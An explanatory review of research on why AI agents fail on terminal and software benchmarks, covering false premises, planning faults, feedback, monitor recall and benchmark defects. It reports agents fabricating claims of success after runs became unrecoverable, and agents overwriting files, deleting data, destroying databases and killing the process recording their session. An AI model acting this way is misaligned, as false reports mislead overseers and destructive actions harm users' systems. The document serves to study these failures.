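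In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated success at some point, claiming results or completion based on false evidence. (The 15% in the table covers only the runs where this was the main behaviour.) The fabrication began at or after lock-in 84% of the time, and its median starting point was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate because the run has become unrecoverable. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits the reverse. An agent that starts faking results has stopped trying to recover, so the faking may sometimes have made the run unrecoverable. In either case, the false claim usually came after the mistake that caused the run to fail.

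### Detecting failure from outside

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an observer could catch a failing run in time. They cut off each of 600 runs, half of them failures, at several points and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge from the opening part whether the run had already locked in. This monitor caught 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. About 82% of its alarms were correct.

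The requirements helped because many failures are invisible without them. Writing web pages in /app looks like good work unless you know that the site belongs in the repository. With the requirements, the monitor's recall rose from 15% to 32% for false premises and from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements. It barely changed for environment errors (38% to 42%), which show in the agent's behaviour whatever the task. The monitor raised false alarms on only 2–3% of the early parts of successful runs, so it was not simply guessing that hard-looking tasks would fail.

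Even with the requirements, the monitor missed about two-thirds of the false-premise failures, and it flagged fewer than 9% of all failures before lock-in. One likely reason is that it could read the log but could not run commands to check what the log left out. In the website run, for example, the log up to step 22 contains little to show which directory the agent was in.

### Differences between scaffolds

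Epistemic errors were the largest group of failures in all 21 pairings of model and scaffold, ranging from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. The scaffold greatly affected how often some models passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its runs in mini-SWE-agent, 30% in OpenHands and 40% in Terminus 2. But epistemic errors made up a similar share of its failures in each (57%, 62% and 58%), so the better scaffolds seem to have reduced failures of every kind rather than unchecked assumptions in particular. Claude's share varied more, from 57% in OpenHands to 80% in Terminus 2. Each share is based on only about 50 to 70 failures, so a gap of 10 percentage points or so between two pairings could easily be chance.

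### How reliable the labels are

False premises are hard to separate from other causes. Zhao and colleagues present the sudo run as a typical false premise, but it also fits their definition of output misreading. It could even count as a knowledge gap, because an agent that knew containers often run as administrator and lack sudo would not have drawn the wrong conclusion. The study's annotators, who shared a model-written draft, agreed well about causes (a kappa of 0.83), but that shows only that they applied the categories in the same way.

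The problem persists with current models. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reviews attempts by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 85 hard tasks based on scientific software. The most common cause of failure was code that didn't match the codebase's conventions, which accounted for 71% of Fable's failures and 65% of Astra's. In one task, both models wrote code that ran but left out a rule for when to keep the previous time step. The result matched the reference at low resolution but diverged at high resolution. The failed code doesn't show whether the models assumed that the program followed the usual rule or didn't know the local one.

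A step can also look like a mistake in hindsight without having lowered the agent's chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm directly in 47 failed runs by the open model Qwen3.6-27B on software bugs that it sometimes fixed. They rebuilt the state of the machine after selected steps and let the agent continue from each one many times, limited to the number of steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point, and a step is harmful if that chance drops.

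Four judge models, all from OpenAI, then labelled the first mistake in each run using the rules that Rahman and colleagues had written for their annotators. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not fall at the labelled step. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at five of the ten labels that Shen and colleagues tested. These results show that reading a log carefully is a poor way to find the step where a run's chance of success fell, though they do not directly test Zhao and colleagues' labels, which mark the decisive error instead of the first mistake.

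A failed run may have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no turning point in about 43% of their failed runs. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failure, so some of those errors probably mark an arbitrary point in a gradual decline.

Shen and colleagues' measurements nevertheless support the idea that runs go wrong early and quietly. The largest drop in the chance of success came 28% of the way through the median run, close to Zhao and colleagues' figure of about a quarter. In 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit, and 81% of the steps where it occurred only read information. In one run, a file search at step 6 changed nothing on the machine but turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program, and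 its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. In the four runs that Shen and colleagues read closely, the largest drop usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis.

Zhao and colleagues excluded from their sample 1,197 planned runs that ended abnormally or never finished, because incomplete logs are hard to annotate. Infrastructure problems caused most of these losses, but excluding runs that timed out could also remove agents that were stuck in long loops or waiting on a command.

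### Correcting the belief

If false beliefs cause failures, correcting them should help. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, tested this with 400 runs by four open models on SWE-bench Pro. These models expose their full reasoning. A language model extracted every claim in it that was checkable against the task description, the original code or its documentation. An agent built on the same model, with access to the code, then gathered evidence and judged each claim supported, refuted or unresolved.

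The average run contained 191 checkable claims, and at least 9.6% of all claims were false. The agents were wrong less often about what the task required (5.5% of these claims were false) than about how the existing code worked (13.5%) or whether a planned fix would work (14.7%). Only about one in nine confirmed errors involved a nonexistent or wrong object, such as a misnamed field. More often, the agent named a real function but was wrong about its behaviour.

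For the 188 patches that failed their tests, the researchers worked out what was wrong with the code and searched the agent's reasoning for a false claim that could explain it. They found one for 127 patches, or about two-thirds. They then replayed each run to just before submission, told the agent the truth about the claim and asked it to revise the patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 89% of cases.

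One of these claims came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to make a program reject invalid settings for the Redis database. It wrote a validation function and asserted that the program would call the function automatically when loading its configuration. The program called such functions only for the top-level sections of the configuration, so the new one never ran. The code was otherwise sound, and a test with an invalid setting would have disproved the claim.

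But false beliefs are also common in successful runs. Wang, Huang and colleagues found at least one false belief in 96.7% of them, and the two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both solved their tasks. Some false claims concern code that the patch never uses. Agents discover others in time to correct them. Qwen3.8-27B assumed that a library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, but dropped the assumption after one of its own checks failed. Only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs was linked to a defect, so an agent told to verify everything it believes would waste most of its effort.

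The replay also cannot show that the agent would have found the right answer by checking, because the correcting message supplied it. False beliefs explain many individual defects, but correcting every linked claim at once solved only 11.7% of the failed tasks, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the behaviour that had improved.

### Newer models

Zhao and colleagues studied models from 2025, and no pairing passed more than 45% of its runs. Later models also fail to catch their mistakes, though many of them do run checks. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify failed Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs by their main cause, for four models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The most common cause for all four was poor verification, which covers stopping too early, skipping checks and running weak ones, and it accounted for 47% to 60% of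 failures. Claude Opus 4.6 most often ran a check that was too shallow to catch the problem (36% of its failures), while GPT-5.3-Codex most often skipped the check or ran a wrong one (47%). Repeated steps were the main cause of at most 7% of any model's failures.

These figures neither confirm nor contradict the 30.7% for false premises, because Hua and colleagues had no such category. They would presumably have counted an untested belief as poor verification. *Meta-Task* (2026) reports yet another leading cause. Of 146 failed runs, 47.3% failed because a summary dropped an important constraint from the agent's history, and 32.9% because the agent's checks passed but missed cases in the official tests. The share of failures attributed to any one cause depends heavily on the agent and the categories used.

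An experiment on current models does not need such categories. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 coding requests from the histories of real Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting with the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests graded every request, but nobody told the agent the results.

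The models completed 95% of requests on average when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with every test passing. Part of the gap comes from small errors adding up. At 95% per request, 36% of 20-request chains would contain no miss, close to the 39% that had no missed request or broken test. But a miss also made the next request harder. GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 89% when one was, and 69% when three or more were. Difficult stretches of a project could produce the same pattern, so Cuadron and Gupta also had the models attempt the same requests on the developers' own code. The models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often there than on code containing an unnoticed mistake. When the agents' own code had passed the hidden tests, they did nearly as well building on it as on the developers' code.

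These agents did test their work, so "never check" is too strong. They submitted once their own tests passed, but those tests did little to reduce the chance of a miss. One possible reason is that an agent that misunderstands a request will write the same misunderstanding into its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a case where the tests were weak even though the agent understood the task. Given precise specifications, a strong agent wrote correct programs every time, but its tests were incomplete. They never checked that certain keys belonged to a user rather than a login session, so they passed even when the researchers planted that fault. A weak test suite is therefore not proof that an agent held a false belief, although it would fail to catch one.

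Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether agents would repair more of their mistakes if told that something was wrong. After a failed request, some agents received a message that verification had failed, with no hint of the cause, and had one chance to make repairs. Averaged over the ten models, agents repaired 18% of newly failing tests without the message and 41% with it. Restarting on the same code without the message did not help. Since the message contained no information about the task, the additional repairs must have drawn on knowledge and skills that the agents already had. This is better evidence for the view than any label, because it separates not suspecting a mistake from not knowing how to fix it. The view has limits, though, since most of the failing tests still failed after the repair round. Agents may have lacked the knowledge to fix some of them, and may have been unable to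 find the mistakes behind others from so little information.

Agents can also get stuck when they have reason to doubt that they can succeed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents bugs to fix on machines with a deliberate obstacle, such as source files that the agent had no right to change. In the sudo case, by contrast, the agent had the rights but believed it did not. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 98.6% of runs produced enough evidence to show this, after an average of 7.5 steps. The agents then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34% of the runs used up their entire budget of 80 steps. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never ran out of steps and made only 10 or 11 more calls. A program decided when the evidence was sufficient, so some agents may have seen the relevant messages without understanding them. But giving agents a tool for handing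 the problem to a human reduced the share of runs that used up their budget from 34% to 6.7%, without changing how quickly the evidence appeared. Many of the agents evidently had enough information to stop but no accepted way to do so.

### Testing beliefs before acting on them

One proposed remedy makes the agent look for reasons it might be wrong before it changes anything. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes BlackSwan, a system that allows read-only actions but holds back any action that would change the environment. The agent first states what the action should accomplish, then lists specific ways that expectation could be wrong and tests those possibilities against the environment.

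In the website run, a procedure like this would not stop the agent at the silent `cd`, but it would stop it when it tried to write the first page. The agent would expect the page to go into the repository. One reason for doubt would be that the current directory might be somewhere else, which a single command could check. But the agent would have to think of that possibility, and both people and models are bad at listing assumptions they haven't thought to question. In most of Shen and colleagues' runs, the agent's chances of success had already dropped by its first edit, so a check at that point would come too late to prevent the wrong belief but early enough to stop the agent from building on it.

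## The view that planning faults and thin feedback prevent recovery

An agent that starts from a false belief can still finish its task if it discovers the mistake and changes course, but this rarely happens. The third explanation is that most failed runs begin with a fault in the agent's plan or reasoning, and the agent then stays stuck because its environment gives too little sign of what went wrong.

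The main evidence is a map of failures by Rahman and colleagues, who analysed 2,518 trajectories. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and its variants, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, and 102 from BixBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. (They call the Terminal-Bench runs "computer use", a term that more often means clicking through a graphical screen.)

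### Root faults and their consequences

Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging each step by what the agent knew at the time. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted all 6,967 labelled mistakes from the software and terminal runs using a prepared list of 88 types in ten families. Of the 88 types, 78 occurred.

The model also judged whether each mistake was a new error, called a root fault, or a consequence of an earlier mistake, called a cascade. For each cascade, the model had to name the step that caused it. In the website run that Zhao and colleagues described, the belief that `cd` had worked would be a root fault, and the `git add` command that Git rejected 21 steps later would be a cascade.

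| Family | Examples | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Invalid commands, wrong options, repeated actions | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | Unworkable strategies, ignored constraints | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | False assumptions, misdiagnosed causes | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Wrong directory, missing set-up | 6.9% | 75% |
| Six smaller families | Stopping too early, weak tests, lost context | 13.2% | 45% |

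Invalid actions, such as commands the machine rejects, are the most common mistakes, but they usually result from a mistake some steps earlier. Action mistakes make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while planning and reasoning mistakes together make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes.

The case against planning in particular is weaker. More than half of the planning faults are themselves cascades, so a bad plan often results from an earlier error. Action faults are so numerous that they still account for about 1,100 root faults, compared with about 770 for planning and 520 for reasoning. Planning and reasoning are the leading source of root faults only when counted together.

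These labels are also fairly rough. When a second model repeated the labeling, the two models agreed moderately on the family (a kappa of 0.66) and on root versus cascade (0.64), but poorly on the exact type (0.30). A flawed overall strategy was the most common type, but the models agreed too little on types for their ranking to deserve much weight.

### Recovery after the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues identified a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of these runs, never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%, and carried on without correcting it in 72.6%. The researchers call the combination of no recovery, no detection and no correction the signature of long-horizon failure, but it occurred in only 13.7% of the runs. If the three were independent, they would coincide in about 19%.

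The combination is uncommon because software agents and terminal agents fail in different ways. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time, yet solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one. Terminal agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback. A software project usually comes with tests, which can expose an error the agent missed and confirm that a repair worked. Many terminal tasks have no equivalent check. Agents in general depended on such signals, and when nothing was visibly broken, they caught a mistake in only about one run in seven.

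But nobody varied the feedback in this comparison, and the tasks differed in other ways. By a rough calculation from the published shares, agents whose runs had no labelled mistake succeeded about 77% of the time on software tasks and 52% on terminal tasks, so the terminal tasks were harder from the start. In runs with a labelled mistake, success was much lower on terminal tasks (19%) but only slightly lower on software tasks (72%). Good feedback could explain the small difference on software tasks, but many of the labelled software mistakes may also have done little harm. That would fit the restart experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which most labelled first mistakes did not lower the chance of success.

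Noticing a mistake also made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. Terminal agents recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of those where they didn't, and software agents recovered equally often either way. Pooling all the runs makes noticing look harmful, because agents notice mistakes most often in terminal tasks, where recovery is rare. The terminal agents apparently lacked a correct diagnosis or a workable repair, rather than a warning.

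The 30.5% also depends on a strict definition of recovery, which requires solving the whole task. An agent that repairs its first mistake but later fails for another reason counts as not having recovered. *When to Intervene?*, which covers web and desktop tasks, counts an error as recovered once the agent has removed that problem. By that standard, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. In 172 of those 725 cases, the agent showed no visible sign of having recognised the error, which fits the finding that noticing matters little.

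Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the scaffold. Their data can't fully rule out an effect of the scaffold, because the terminal and software runs had only mini-SWE-agent in common. The terminal runs also used Terminus 2, while the software runs also used SWE-agent and OpenHands.

### What a terminal reveals

Terminal feedback may not seem thin. *Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), lists what a terminal returns: normal output, error messages, exit codes (numbers that show whether a program succeeded), records of changed lines, stack traces and logs. Zhao and colleagues also found that error signals were about as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and that the difference was how often the agent reacted to them.

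The two positions are compatible if one separates feedback about commands from feedback about the task. A terminal reliably shows that a program is missing or that a file doesn't exist, but not that a program which ran without errors was the wrong one to run. In software work, the project's tests provide some of this missing feedback. Consistent with this account, 88% of failed terminal runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct, compared with 71% of failed software runs.

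Recovery rates for different kinds of error also support this view. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to recover from its own failures. They then used a language model, with manual checks, to judge how often the trained model recovered from each of five kinds of error on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It recovered more than 32% of the time only from mistakes in using commands, which a terminal tends to report at once. It recovered less often from faulty plans, incorrect results, inadequate checks and poor use of time or steps, which often produce no error message.

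A model's next action can also depend on where the scaffold places an error message in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* when they gave 13 open models the same error feedback in different positions. When the scaffold removed the failed exchange from the history, Llama models failed badly at deciding whether to stop. Keeping that exchange and presenting the error as a new message from the user avoided the problem, although no single method was best for every model.

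The gap in terminal feedback is most dangerous when a command does harm, because a deletion that works as requested produces no error to alert the agent or fail the outcome test. Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs for unsafe actions and found 65, mostly overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13). None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many happened late in long runs, when the agent was trying to free space or resources. One agent killed the process recording its session, and the run still counted as solved.

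Such cases were rare among solved runs. One model judge found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of about 1,150 (roughly 0.3%), and another found one in 14 (roughly 1.2%). However, benchmark containers hold little of value, and the same actions on a working machine could do far more harm. More than half of the 65 unsafe actions were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct, so even careful step labels miss many of them.

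### Mistakes that come in streaks

Agents are more likely to take a wrong step right after another wrong step. In the software runs, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, about 14 times the 3.0% rate after a correct step. In the terminal runs, the rate was 58.1% after a wrong step, about 11 times the 5.3% rate after a correct one.

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a step has a 5% chance of being wrong after a correct step and a 60% chance after a wrong one. After a mistake, each further step has a 40% chance of being correct, so a streak of wrong steps lasts 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps on average. Streaks of correct steps last 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average. Wrong steps therefore make up 2.5/22.5, or 11%, of the total, close to the 10.9% in the real terminal runs.

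As in the earlier example of errors in bursts, more runs contain no mistakes. About 13% of 40-step runs have none, compared with 1% if mistakes occurred independently at the same 11% rate.

Some of this clustering comes from differences between runs. Of the 1,851 terminal runs, 1,022 contain no wrong steps. In the other 829, a little under a quarter of the steps are wrong, so even if mistakes fell at random within those runs, a wrong step would be followed by another almost a quarter of the time. The actual figure is 58%, which suggests that mistakes also cluster within runs.

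Still, the excess does not prove that one mistake causes the next. A single bad decision can take ten commands to carry out, and annotators may mark all ten as wrong. Root faults made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last, which is consistent with late steps mostly following from early ones. Sinha and colleagues measured self-conditioning, where a model makes more errors after seeing its own, and this would also produce streaks. The two mechanisms need different remedies, because clearing old mistakes from the history should help with self-conditioning but would not undo a bad decision's effects on the machine.

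### Plans and test results as remedies

If agents fail because they plan badly and lack feedback, giving them a plan or better feedback should help. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried both in *LongCLI-Bench*. They started with 958 university programming assignments and 50 workflows from real jobs, discarded those that Codex could already handle or that were hard to grade consistently, and kept 20. The average task involves 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code, and would take an expert over 1,000 minutes, compared with 207 minutes for a task in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

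Each task has two sets of tests, one for the new requirements and one to check that existing features still work. A run counts as a pass only if every test in both sets passes. It also gets a step score, the percentage of required sub-steps it completed. Of the nine pairings of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Claude Code did best, passing 16.7% of the time. These agents date from February 2026 or earlier.

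Feng and colleagues report that most runs stall below 30% completion, though the average share across the nine pairings is exactly half, ranging from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in OpenHands. They infer that agents usually fail in the early stages. But a step score measures what works at the end, not when the agent went wrong. A late edit that stops a program from compiling could cause nearly every test to fail.

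They also read 50 failed runs, mostly from Codex and Claude Code, and found few simple coding slips. In a common pattern, the agent ran a command, got an error, made a superficial patch and got the same error when it reran the command, repeating this until it ran out of steps. They do not say how many runs followed this pattern. Some agents mistook a problem in the environment for a bug in the code and kept editing the code. Others forgot earlier constraints or broke features that had worked.

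Feng and colleagues then compared several kinds of help for two of the agents. In the self-correction condition, the agent made up to three attempts and received the test results after each failure. In the plan condition, a human gave the agent the key steps at the start, but no code. In the interactive condition, the agent could ask a human for guidance up to three times.

| Help given | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | Minutes |
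| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-correction with test results | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Human guidance on request | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Their abstract describes the gains from self-correction as "marginal", but test results more than doubled one agent's pass rate and more than tripled the other's. The human plan did better than self-correction by less than one task in 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Its clear advantage was speed, with agents needing well under half the time.

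Extra attempts alone cannot explain the benefit of test results. With three independent attempts and no feedback, the two agents solved 20% and 25% of the tasks at least once, compared with 40% and 55% with feedback. This is better evidence for the importance of feedback than the contrast between software and terminal tasks, because the tasks and agents were the same in both conditions. It also fits Cuadron and Gupta's finding that simply being told that verification had failed led agents to repair many more of their mistakes.

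The plan condition is harder to interpret. Agents clearly did better with a human plan, but a good plan for an unfamiliar project contains facts as well as strategy. A planner who writes "change the scheduler before the memory manager" also tells the agent that the two are connected. The improvement might come from better planning or from correcting the agent's assumptions about the project.

### The agent's own history as an obstacle

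Agents may also fail to recover when the environment contains all the information they need. Allowing more steps gives them more chances to gather information but helps little. In *CodeTracer*, a large collection of annotated agent runs, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared success under different step limits. GPT-5 solved 47.1% of tasks within 40 steps and no more with 150. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38.0% within 40 steps and 41.7% within 100, but did not improve beyond that, although the average number of tokens it used rose from about 490,000 at 40 steps to 890,000 at 150 or more. Li and colleagues found that agents with an early wrong hypothesis tended to use the additional steps for redundant exploration and trial-and-error edits.

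Restarting can work better than continuing. Shen and colleagues picked a point in each of 30 failed software runs, at step 7 on average, where a restart looked more promising than carrying on. They restarted the agent there, limited to the steps that remained. It succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% if it had continued. The true gap is probably smaller, because they chose points where continuing looked unusually poor. The project and its feedback were the same in both cases, but the continuing agent also had its earlier reasoning in the prompt and any changes it had made on the machine, and these evidently made success less likely.

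Recovery also seems to be a skill that training can improve. To build their training data, Xie and colleagues let the open model Qwen3.5-9B fail at terminal tasks and saved the history and the state of the machine. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed but received no details from the hidden tests. The researchers kept about 10,000 of its successful repairs, so in those cases a capable enough agent could work out the problem from the information already available.

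They trained the small model on some of these repairs and then used reinforcement learning, in which it practised both on fresh tasks and on recovering from its own recent failures. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. Standard reinforcement learning, without the recovery practice, reached 28.0%. The gap between the two methods is about six of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The trained model also beat the original by 7 to 12 percentage points in three scaffolds it had not trained with. The terminal's feedback was no richer than before, so thin feedback cannot be the whole reason the original model stayed stuck.

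### A check from IT operations

IT operations are a useful comparison because engineers investigating an outage have plenty of logs and measurements but often no test that confirms the cause. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined 310 runs on ITBench, where agents trace the causes of simulated faults in computer systems. The agents used Codex with one of three models. The researchers classified the problems in each run with MAST, a list of 14 failure patterns originally designed for teams of agents.

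Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful of the three models, showed 2.6 different failure patterns on average, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, the least successful. Sebin and colleagues interpret the higher numbers as the result of small early errors that lead to more errors. That would match the streaks in Rahman and colleagues' data, but a count of patterns does not show which came first, and weaker models may just make more unrelated mistakes.

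Repetition was a poor sign of failure. It appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, and Gemini 3 Flash repeated itself more in successful runs than in failed ones. Engineers often have to check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked. The loops in LongCLI-Bench were harmful because the agent kept repairing the wrong thing. A scaffold that stopped every repeated command would also interrupt useful work.

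Some results count against both parts of this view. Kimi K2 often identified the right next step but then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. This mismatch between reasoning and action appeared in 92% of its failed runs, and neither a bad plan nor a lack of feedback explains it. In about a quarter of its failed runs, the agent drifted off the task, often because a minor tool error led it to abandon the outage and debug its own investigation scripts. When this happened, reacting to feedback took the agent further from a solution.

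The study is less clear about verification. It names incorrect verification as the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but later lists it among the flaws from which agents can recover. Both could be true if incorrect verification is common in successful runs too, but more common in failed ones. In that case, calling it "fatal" is too strong.

### Two descriptions of the same errors

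In many runs, planning faults and unchecked assumptions are two labels for the same error rather than rival causes, because a plan depends on beliefs about the machine and the task. An agent that wrongly believes a bug is in the parser, for example, will plan to rewrite the parser. One annotator could correctly label this a false assumption, and another could correctly label it a strategy that could not work.

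The two codebooks group similar mistakes differently. Zhao and colleagues blamed false premises for 30.7% of failures and counted neglected requirements separately, but placed both in a broad group of epistemic errors. Rahman and colleagues spread similar mistakes over several families, putting false assumptions under reasoning, wrong directories and unchecked states under tools and environment, and ignored constraints under planning. The silent `cd` in the website run could fit three of their types in two families. Their judges agreed poorly on exact types, which suggests that mistakes are often hard to assign to a single type.

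The two studies also drew on the same public collection of runs, CodeTracer. It supplied most of Zhao and colleagues' data, and Rahman and colleagues took terminal runs from it, covering five of the same models. So where the studies emphasise different causes, the difference probably comes more from their definitions than from the agents. Because they share a source, their agreement that failures start early is not independent confirmation.

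When labeling a failure, the choice of step matters as much as the choice of category. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, model judges placed 31% of their first-mistake labels on edits, but edits made up only 6% of the steps with the largest measured drop in the chance of success. Most of these drops came earlier, while the agent was reading files and settling on a diagnosis. Reviewers who mark the edit instead of the earlier step will tend to classify the failure as a bad fix or a bad plan rather than a wrong belief.

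Some errors come only from poor planning, and others only from a false belief. The agent that planned to pick up a second cube while its gripper still held the first made a planning error, because its own plan had put the first cube there. The agent that wrote a sound validation function for Redis, which the program never called, had a reasonable plan and one false belief. To find out which kind of error is more common, researchers could restart the same failed runs from an early step, giving some agents a corrected fact and others a better sequence of actions that reveals no new facts. Existing experiments have tested similar interventions, but on different tasks. Correcting false claims just before submission repaired most of the defects linked to them and solved 11.7% of the failed tasks, while human plans provided at the start of LongCLI-Bench tasks raised pass rates by 27 to 42 percentage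 points. Timing alone could explain much of that difference, because a plan at the start can prevent mistakes that a correction at the end would have to undo.

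## The view that benchmarks and test software account for part of the failures

A run can fail because the tests contradict the instructions, a sound solution needs more time than the limit allows, or the test software crashes before the agent types its first command. The explanations so far leave out these causes and attribute failed runs to the agent's mistakes. Studies that sort failures by cause may therefore attribute faults in the benchmark to the agent.

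### Faulty tasks

Claude Opus 4 solved 43% of Terminal-Bench's original 80 tasks, and in June Terminal-Bench (2025) announced that an agent from the company Warp had reached 52%. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, had 89 harder tasks. Six months later the project released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of them.

Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the repairs dealt with three kinds of fault. Nine tasks relied on something outside the container that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight gave the agent too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. In the rest, the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different query engine, so an agent could fail by following the instructions.

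Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most from the repairs. Its pass rate rose by 12.1 percentage points, or nearly 11 of the 89 tasks. If the whole gain came from the 28 repaired tasks, its pass rate on those tasks rose by about 38 points. After the repairs, every task was solved by at least one agent.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1 and found that their ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Version 2.0 could therefore be trusted for choosing between agents, but it was less reliable for studying their failures. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens in runs that version 2.0 had marked as failures went to work that version 2.1 verifies as solvable.

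The faulty tasks affect some of the evidence for the other explanations. Hua and colleagues attributed 47% to 60% of their failed runs on version 2.0 to poor verification. An agent that wrote a correct PostgreSQL query and failed a Spark SQL test could easily look as though it hadn't checked its work. Sorting the failures again without the 28 faulty tasks would show how much that figure changes.

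### Time limits, hardware and scaffolds

The same commands can pass on one machine and fail on another. Suppose a task has a 30-minute limit and requires a program that takes 20 minutes to compile on a fast processor and 40 on a slow one. The agent's score then depends on which machine it gets. Too little memory can also make the task fail, because the system may kill the compiler before it finishes. Researchers call such differences infrastructure noise.

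For version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need. They then chose reasonable settings that were still generous enough not to affect the results. Frontier models now rarely or never reach the eight-hour limit. Terminal-Bench reports that most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its maximum output length. A refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the work.

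One model, Claude Sonnet 5, still sometimes ran out of time or hit the output length limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, which might have helped. The test set-up may therefore have caused some of Sonnet 5's failures, although a model that writes that much is also working inefficiently.

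Time limits also explain part of the difference between scaffolds, which can be large. In Zhao and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed twice as many runs in one scaffold as in another. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 on version 2.1 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, because the model could do the work in Terminus 2 but had been running out of time.

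Published scores for a single model can differ for such reasons even on the same tasks. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's report and at about 81% in Anthropic's tests with mini-SWE-agent. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists it at 83.4% with Codex and 78.2% with Terminus 2. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by almost ten points, or about nine tasks.

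### Harder tasks brought failure back

If faulty tasks and short limits were the main cause of failure, agents should succeed on almost every task once those faults are fixed. They come close on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which runs every model in Terminus 2, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 87.6%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark.

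But these tasks had also become easy. In July 2026, version 3.0 replaced them with 74 new tasks from seven domains, including longer ones and ones that involve networks of several containers. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

Version 4.0, released in August, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that had become too easy, two that models refused, two whose solutions were public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Counting the 19 fixed tasks and the last two removed, about 28% of the tasks in version 3.0 had something wrong with them, even though each had gone through several rounds of human and automated review. The rate in version 2.0 was similar, at 31%.

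The repairs did little for most scores, however. The figures below come from Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0 and the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
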